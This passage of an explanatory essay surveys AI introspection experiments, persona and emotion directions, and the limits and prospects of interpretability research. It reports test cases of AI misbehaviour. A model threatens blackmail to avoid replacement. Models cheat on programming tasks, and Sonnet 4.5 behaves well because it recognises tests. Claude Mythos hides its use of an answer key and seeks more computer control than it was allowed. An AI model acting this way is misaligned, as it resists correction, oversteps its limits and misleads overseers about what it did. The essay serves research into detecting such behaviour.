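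Later work supports this more modest reading. In *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* (2026), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald reproduced the effect in open models. The models could often detect that something had happened without identifying what, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) reports a hit rate of 20% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, but the ability collapsed when the researchers changed the form of the question. The same model could sort injections into four levels of strength with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance.

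Lindsey tested a different kind of self-report by inserting an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's previous answer. When he asked about the word, Claude usually said it was an accident. If he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into Claude's activations before the word appeared, Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word and to invent a reason. Claude therefore seems to consult some record of its earlier state when it decides whether it intended something, although the reason it invents is no more trustworthy than its account of how it does addition.

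These experiments let researchers test a model's report about its own state instead of just believing or dismissing it, but only when someone has planted that state. Nobody has an independent record of what Claude "feels" in an ordinary conversation, so researchers can't use its hit rate for injected words to judge how far to trust its answers about that.

### Directions for traits and emotions

If a model's self-description is unreliable, researchers can try measuring a trait in the model's activations. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues instructed two open models to flatter the user and then to do the opposite. The difference between each model's activations under the two instructions gave them a direction for flattery, and they found directions for malice and for making up facts in the same way.

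Adding one of these directions to the activations made the model show more of the trait. The researchers also trained models further and measured how far each one moved along each direction. This shift correlated strongly with how much of the trait the model then showed (0.76 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect). These correlations are far higher than most questionnaires achieve, partly because the researchers built the direction from examples of the same behaviour they wanted to predict. A model could still flatter in other ways that this direction doesn't capture.

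In 2026, Anthropic's researchers looked for similar directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories about characters who felt those emotions. They then tested the model in an invented scenario in which an AI assistant learns that a manager plans to replace it and finds evidence of his affair. An early version of the model threatened to expose him in 22% of runs. Strengthening the direction for "desperate" made blackmail more common, and strengthening "calm" made it rarer. Strengthening "desperate" also made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks that it couldn't solve honestly. Sometimes its writing showed no sign of emotion when it cheated, so a psychologist who had only the text would have missed the change.

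The researchers call these functional emotions, meaning patterns that affect behaviour somewhat as an emotion would. The experiment shows that the word "desperate" can help predict what the model will do, but not that Claude feels desperate. People often use such words about one another for the same purpose.

### What a psychology of AI would need

A trait is useful if it predicts behaviour in situations that differ from the test. Suppose a researcher measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about history when the user objects. If that figure also predicts how often the model approves bad code because the programmer insists, the researcher has some reason to call it a trait rather than a habit limited to conversations about history. The useful traits for models may not be the ones psychologists found in people. Psychologists included extraversion in questionnaires because it helped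 to describe how people differ, and nobody has shown that models differ in the same ways.

Human norms cause a similar problem. GPT-4 matched six-year-olds on Kosinski's tasks, but it can also write computer programs, which six-year-olds can't, so we can't infer much about its other abilities from the comparison. A score on a human test is usually meaningful because psychologists know how other people score. Models have to be compared with other models. Trott and colleagues began to do this with their 41 models, and found that a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about eight percentage points. But those models came from only five families, and models from one family often share training data and methods, so they shouldn't be counted as 41 independent subjects.

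Researchers also need tests that the models haven't seen. Changing the names in an old story may not be enough, and Pang and colleagues ask for tasks with a radically different structure. Ullman declined to publish a program that generates endless variations, because developers could train on its output. He admitted that his paper was probably "shooting future researchers in the foot" by listing the changes that cause errors. Keeping some tests secret would help, but it would also make them harder for others to check. Developers of a few open models have published the training data, so researchers can search it for the test.

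The results of a psychological test depend on which character the model is playing. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played 1,296 children aged from one to six. The models answered more false-belief questions correctly when they played older children, so a wrong answer from a simulated two-year-old doesn't show what GPT-4 can work out. The helpful assistant that people usually talk to is also a character, which developers train the model to play. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues recorded three open models playing 275 characters and found that the activations differed mainly by how closely the character resembled this assistant. Conversations about a user's distress or the model's own nature tended to move the models away from it. To learn how the assistant behaves, researchers should therefore also test it late in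 such conversations. They have to test other characters to learn what the network can do.

Developmental psychologists learn a lot by following children as they grow, and researchers could follow a model through training in more detail. They can save copies of the model during training, give each copy the same test, and even start again with different data. In Lindsey's experiments, models trained only to predict text often claimed to notice an injected thought when he hadn't injected one, and did no better than chance overall. The ability to tell whether a thought has been injected seems to come from the later training that produces the assistant. Anyone who tested only the finished model might have concluded that the ability comes from training on what people write about their own minds.

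A model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it, so some tests should look like ordinary use.

When a model's answers fit more than one explanation, researchers have to combine behavioural tests with measurements inside the model, as *The Personality Illusion* recommends. Adu's flower would be a good test case. Researchers could train a probe on other stories to detect whether a character can see an object, then apply it to Adu's story. If the probe shows that Adu can see the flower but the model still answers that he will go to the chest, the model represented enough of the scene and the error came later. If the probe finds nothing, de Haan's explanation becomes more likely, and stating what Adu sees should both change the probe's reading and correct the answer.

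## Whether the ignorance is temporary

Hardly anyone who works on language models claims to understand them well. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of models' hidden reasoning. As Yudkowsky and Soares recount, Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. A partner at the firm later acknowledged that the statement wasn't true. People in the field disagree more about how far their understanding lags and whether it will catch up.

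### How far behind neuroscience?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that neuroscientists understand brains better than AI researchers understand their models. Yet AI researchers grow the models themselves and can read every number in them, while neuroscientists can't record every cell in a brain. If the claim is right, poor access can't be what holds AI researchers back. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the lag partly to neuroscience being older and better funded, but they also take it as a sign that interpretability is hard. They guess that interpretability is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to being able to deal with AI's biggest problems.

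Their standard is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Its engineers could have said what every number in it meant and predicted with some confidence how changing one would affect the program. Nobody can do this for a language model, so people understand language models far less well than ordinary software. But nobody can do it for a brain either, so the example doesn't help decide between AI research and neuroscience.

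Olah lists reasons his job is easier than a neuroscientist's. He can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs without noise, then go back to the same neurons, which haven't changed. He knows the sign and strength of every connection and can edit them one at a time. Researchers everywhere can study identical copies of a network, so one team can build on another's work on the same neuron. Image networks also reuse the same weights across the whole picture, so by his count the early stages of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 different neurons, compared with about 150 million in the human primary visual cortex.

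AI researchers have a decisive advantage in studying single units. They know the exact rule for each unit and can search for the input that activates it most, while doctors can show a patient only a few hundred pictures.

The comparison is closer for small circuits. Nanda and his colleagues explained the network that adds on a circle more completely than anyone has explained a circuit in an animal, partly because they could test every possible sum. But they had trained a tiny network on a single task, while the crab's stomach circuit and the fly's feeding pathway are working parts of real animals. The nearest equivalents in a commercial model are the traces from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts. The crab's circuit has an obvious boundary and a limited job, whereas the same layers of a language model take part in everything the model does.

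Neither neuroscientists nor AI researchers can explain how a person or a model arrives at an ordinary answer. But neuroscientists have a rough map of the brain that holds from one person to the next. If a patient suddenly loses the ability to speak, a neurologist knows where to look for the damage. AI researchers have no comparable map of one language model that they can expect to fit the next. So Yudkowsky and Soares are right about whole systems, but wrong if they mean that researchers know less about each part of a model than about each part of a brain.

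### A small and young field

Interpretability may be behind simply because few people have worked on it for long. Goodfire guesses in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that fewer than 150 people do it full time. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Neuroscience has tens of thousands of researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that, in early 2025, interpretability had about 0.1% as many people and 0.01% as much funding as work on making AI more capable. They once told a large foundation that it should spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way, and they still think so.

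The view that time and money will close the gap is plausible for work that people already know how to do. Once biologists could trace neurons through microscope images, for example, they could finish the map of the fly's brain by spending 33 person-years on corrections. But biologists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of the worm for four decades and still can't use it to predict the worm's neural activity well. They need other measurements, and perhaps other ideas, besides more tracing.

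Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that AI researchers have already spent enough to judge the results, which they call "roughly nonexistent". They list methods that looked promising and then disappointed:

- A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In 2020, researchers found that the maps barely changed when they set some of the network's layers to random values, so the maps couldn't have been showing what those layers had learned.
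- In the language model BERT, researchers found a neuron with a clear theme in one collection of sentences. In another collection, the same neuron responded most strongly to sentences of a different kind.
- Google DeepMind's researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that were involved in one task. When they changed the format of the task slightly, those parts did the job less well.

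These failures are a good reason to distrust an explanation that nobody has tested on new material, but they don't show that such explanations are impossible. Hendrycks and Hiscott also write that no finding in the field has stood the test of time, which is too strong. Other teams have refined the account of how small networks add numbers on a circle, but the refined account still includes the circle. Two months before Hendrycks and Hiscott's article appeared, the team studying Haiku had predicted that replacing Texas with California inside the model would change its answer from Austin to Sacramento, and it did.

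### Waiting for a theory

More effort may not help if researchers are describing models in the wrong terms. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field needs philosophers as lasting partners to clarify its concepts and refine its methods. Researchers from more than a dozen organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, listed the field's unsolved problems in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). They still disagree on the basic question of whether the parts of a model are its neurons, directions in its activations or larger geometric shapes.

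Engineers have worked without a theory before. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines from 1712, and James Watt later made such engines far more efficient. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of heat engines only in 1824. The science that grew out of it, thermodynamics, sets a limit on the share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

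With steam at 373 kelvin (100 °C) and a condenser at 293 kelvin (20 °C), both measured from absolute zero, an engine's efficiency can't exceed about 21%, however well someone builds it. Nobody could have found this limit by studying the valves of one engine more closely.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, cite this precedent and that of aeroplanes, which flew before anyone had a good theory of flight. They argue that a theory, which they call "learning mechanics", is emerging. It would treat training much as physics treats motion, with the weights moving step by step down the slope of the error. Researchers already know the rule for each step and can measure every quantity involved. The obstacle is complexity, because billions of weights affect one another and nobody has a simple description of the training data.

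As evidence, Simon and colleagues point to simplified networks whose training mathematicians can work out exactly. Other networks become easier to analyse when researchers treat their layers as infinitely wide, much as physicists treat a gas as having infinitely many molecules. Researchers have also begun to separate the effects of settings such as the step size, and they keep finding the same behaviour in very different networks.

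The most familiar evidence is a set of simple laws about performance. For example, the part of a model's error that training can remove may fall with the number of weights, N, according to

error = c × N^(−a)

where c and a are constants that researchers fit to smaller models. If a is 0.1, a model with ten times as many weights has about 79% of the error, and one with a hundred times as many has about 63%. A company can use such a law to predict how well a model will do before paying to train it.

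But the law doesn't explain how the model will translate a sentence or why it will refuse a request. Simon and colleagues say their theory mainly describes averages over the whole network, and that they shouldn't try to make it describe everything. They expect it to work alongside interpretability, as physics does alongside biology. A complete learning mechanics might explain why so many networks learn similar features without explaining why Haiku chose "rabbit".

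The steam engine is also an imperfect precedent, because its builders lacked only a general theory and knew what every part was for. The builders of a language model lack a general theory and also don't know what most of the parts are for, so solving one problem won't automatically solve the other.

If the missing piece is an idea, nobody can predict when someone will have it. Carnot's theory of heat engines came 112 years after Newcomen's steam engine. But understanding can improve suddenly, as it did for networks that multiply modulo 113. Researchers had the weights all along, and the weights made sense once someone put the numbers in a different order.

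### A target that moves

The worm biologists study today has essentially the same nervous system as the one they mapped in 1986, so old results are still useful. Language models are replaced sooner. By the time outside researchers had tried to reproduce Anthropic's findings about Claude 3.5 Haiku in several open models, the company had moved on to much more capable models. The advantage Olah described, that copies of a network are identical, applies only while people keep studying the same network.

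If companies replace models faster than anyone can study them, the gap can widen even while researchers learn more every year. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this because each generation of models is usually much more complex than the last, and they doubt interpretability will catch up at its current pace.

New models also behave in ways that the old methods don't cover. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, notes that most techniques work poorly on models that reason at length and use tools over many steps. An attribution graph explains the choice of a single token. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, and a person needs three hours to understand each graph, understanding all the graphs would take 15,000 hours, or about seven and a half working years. The graphs still wouldn't explain what the model learned from a web page it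 opened halfway through.

The turnover matters less if findings carry over from one model to the next, and the evidence on that is mixed. The small open model Gemma 2 2B takes the same step through Texas as Haiku does, but some open models don't seem to store a planned rhyme at the line break. Methods have so far carried over better than particular findings. Newer models can also be easier to study in some ways. They can help with the research, and Cammarata found that modern architectures made an old image network's neurons easier to read.

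### When there is no short explanation

None of these causes rules out a complete explanation some day. A more pessimistic view is that no explanation exists that is short enough for a person to understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph. They argue that if someone could, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model instead. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem long ago.

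Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, turn this intuition into a theorem. Leaving out small terms, it states that

L + S ≥ K

L is the length of the explanation in bits. S is the average number of bits needed to correct the model's predictions, so a higher S means worse performance. If the model gives the right output a probability of 1/8, for example, three bits are enough to identify that output. K is the average length of the shortest program that produces the right output from the input, a quantity known as Kolmogorov complexity.

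Such an inequality follows from an argument about compression. Suppose an explanation is complete enough for a computer to calculate all of the model's predictions from it. The explanation and the corrections together then determine the right output, so they are a description of it. Their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest description.

Suppose a model has to list the capitals of 200 countries. If no rule connects the names and each capital takes 20 bits to specify, K is 4,000 bits. A model that knows them all needs almost no corrections, so a complete explanation of it takes at least about 4,000 bits, or 500 characters of plain text. Anyone could read that much, but a billion such facts would need at least about 2.5 gigabytes, which is too much for a person to read.

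Random data, by contrast, can have a short explanation even when K is high, because S is high too. For 100 tosses of a fair coin, K is usually about 100 bits. S is also about 100 bits, because a model can do no better than give each side a probability of one half.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that in a complex environment, no explanation of an AI system that performs well can be both short and completely faithful. They advise researchers to explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and governments to assume that every explanation will be incomplete.

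The theorem is a good reason not to promise complete explanations, but it applies to explanations that reproduce all of a model's behaviour, so it leaves open how short an account of one procedure can be. An output can always be specified by writing it out in full, so K is never much greater than the output's length. The limit therefore matters only for long outputs, or for many answers taken together. Most of the 2.5 gigabytes in the example would be facts, and researchers might be able to explain how a model looks up a capital without listing the capitals.

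*The limited upside of interpretability* gives a different reason why some ignorance might be permanent. You can add up the numbers from 1 to a million with a formula instead of one by one. Other calculations may be what computer scientists call irreducible, meaning that the quickest way to find the result is to run every step. The essay argues that the behaviour of an advanced AI in the world is plausibly irreducible, because it depends on how the system and its surroundings affect each other. Even someone who understood the model perfectly might then have to run it in the same surroundings to know what it would do. According to the essay, rougher predictions could still hold in new situations, but they would cover less.

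### How hard it is to find a circuit

A short explanation may also exist but be too hard to find. Interpretability researchers often hope that a network uses a small circuit for each ability. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) examines how hard it is for a computer to find such circuits in simple feed-forward networks.

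Suppose a researcher wants to find the smallest group of units that can produce a behaviour on its own. Testing every possible group would take about a billion tests for just 30 units. Cleverer methods can skip many of these tests, but Adolfi and colleagues proved that many questions of this kind are intractable, meaning that no method can answer them quickly for every possible network unless a widely held assumption in computer science is wrong. Many versions that ask only for an approximate answer are intractable too. Complete access to the network doesn't help, because the proof already assumes it.

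These results are about the worst case. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is hard in a similar sense, yet programs have solved the problem for tens of thousands of cities, because the maps people usually work with aren't the hardest possible ones. Similarly, the feed-forward layer of the network that adds on a circle has 512 units, which gives about 10¹⁵⁴ possible groups of units. Nanda's team found the procedure by following regular waves in the activity, without searching through those groups. A network trained by gradient descent on real text may also have plenty of structure that the worst networks lack, though nobody has proved that it has enough.

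Researchers can also settle for finding a circuit that would fail if any single unit were removed. They could remove one unit at a time, leaving it out if the behaviour survives, until they can't remove any more. For 30 units, this takes at most 465 tests. A much smaller circuit may still exist elsewhere in the network. Adolfi and colleagues also found some less demanding questions that a computer can answer efficiently, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

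The hardness results therefore suggest that no general-purpose program will find the smallest circuit in every network, even on a very large computer, but they don't show that language models will remain mysterious. A very capable AI would face the same limit, so it too would have to exploit some regularity in the particular network or settle for an easier question.

### Forecasts and changes of strategy since 2025

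Amodei made the best-known optimistic forecast in April 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that within five to ten years researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a scan that could find a wide range of faults in even very advanced models. But he thought extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and described a race between interpretability and AI progress. His team had found about 30 million features in one model, at most 3% of the billion or more concepts they suspected even a small model contains.

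Google DeepMind's interpretability team became less ambitious in late 2025. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his group would stop trying to understand models completely and instead work on problems that matter for safety, where it could test its progress. Wiblin reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead". In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda recommends a collection of partial methods and says he has come to favor probes, which he calls boring but effective.

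The team gives several reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Sparse autoencoders still make large errors, with no sign that these will go away. Networks partly compensate when researchers remove something, so ablation results are hard to interpret. The team also spent much of 2024 reducing its autoencoders' errors without knowing how small an error would be small enough. It says it learned more by testing whether the autoencoders helped with particular tasks. The team doesn't rule out that complete reverse-engineering could work with more time and investment, and it doesn't want everyone to stop trying.

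One of the team's main examples is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of bad behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction for this awareness by comparing the model's activations on a single pair of prompts. When they subtracted the direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They understood very little of what was happening inside Sonnet, but the direction worked at least as well as features from sparse autoencoders.

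This work is useful, but the 8% figure is hard to interpret. Subtracting a direction could make a model misbehave for reasons unrelated to recognising a test, and Nanda's team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises the new approach more broadly, calling it "quietly broken". It describes the older kind of research as a slow bet that real understanding will prove useful in ways nobody can specify in advance. A team that judges its work by a chosen score may abandon that research too early, just as someone who judged Carnot's work by the output of one mine's pump would have seen no benefit.

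Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to start with large-scale behaviour instead, as meteorologists study pressure and wind rather than single molecules. They favour finding patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthening or weakening those patterns. In practice, this is close to what Nanda's team now recommends and to what Anthropic did with Sonnet. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether anyone should keep funding the detailed work. Cammarata's essay in October 2026 gave supporters of that work a new argument, though it didn't persuade Nanda.

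### Leaving the work to AI

Many researchers hope that AI agents will do the analysis that people don't have time for. If a person spent ten minutes on each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the job would take about 26 working years, and GPT-2 XL is tiny compared with current models. Agents can work on thousands of neurons at once. Goodfire already uses them and expects interpretability tools to improve along with the models they study, which would also help researchers keep up with the rapid turnover of models. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this prediction because it sells such tools, but others have also had encouraging results.

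Researchers have also trained one model to translate another model's activations into English. *The Story So Far*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how Anthropic used such a translator when it tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Mythos had accidentally found an answer key. According to the translation, it reasoned that a very confident answer would "look suspicious". Mythos gave the correct answer with low confidence, so in this case the translation matched its behaviour.

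The translator is itself a neural network that nobody can explain. It may guess when it lacks information, and it may miss kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training. If it is a copy of the model under study, it could share that model's faults. Even an accurate translation of everything a model represents would not show researchers how the model computes it.

The same tests show that Amodei's goal for 2027 is still far off. Researchers used a probe to estimate that Mythos recognised tests between 8% and 17% of the time. They also found features for security risks and unsafe code that were active when it tried to gain more control over a computer than it should have had. When the researchers switched these features off, Mythos became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise dangerous actions. The features' labels were reasonable, but they weren't enough to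 predict this effect.

To find out whether their tools detect most problems, researchers need to know how many problems there are, so they can plant some themselves. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden fault and other teams looked for it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But a high score in such exercises would be only indirect evidence that the tools can find faults nobody planted, which might look quite different.

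### How much understanding is enough?

Whether the ignorance is temporary depends partly on what people want to know. Correcting a model's mistake can require little understanding of how the model works. For example, many models used to make the well-known mistake of ranking 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. In late 2024 the research lab Transluce found that when Llama 3.1 8B made this mistake, some of its most strongly active neurons were associated with dates, Bible verses and the attacks of 11 September. In a Bible or a calendar, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed these neurons, the model gave the right answer.

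Yudkowsky began to applaud when he saw the demonstration, because he had never seen anyone debug a language model's thinking so directly. He also noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program, and that it didn't bring anyone closer to knowing how a model holds a conversation. Both reactions are reasonable. The researchers understood enough to correct that mistake without a general theory or a complete map.

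Medicine often relies on partial understanding. L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, although nobody can explain how a brain decides to move a hand. Doctors can accept this because they test the drug on many patients with similar brains and watch for side effects. Similarly, a company can make a model flatter users less by adjusting a direction in its activations, without being able to explain how the model thinks, as long as it tests the altered model widely. Partial understanding is already good enough for some such jobs and will probably become good enough for many more.

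Guarantees are much harder. Suppose a model carries out a million tasks and does something seriously harmful in one out of every 10,000, or 100 times in all. A probe that catches 90% of these acts is very useful, but it misses ten, and those may be the most unusual. Hendrycks and Hiscott rightly stress that short explanations tend to leave out such unusual cases, where they expect many of the risks to arise. To guarantee that a model will never do a certain thing, researchers would have to account for everything that could lead to it, including combinations of neurons that have not yet been active together. More researchers and better theories would bring them closer, but they may never be able to give such a guarantee for a large model used on open-ended tasks.
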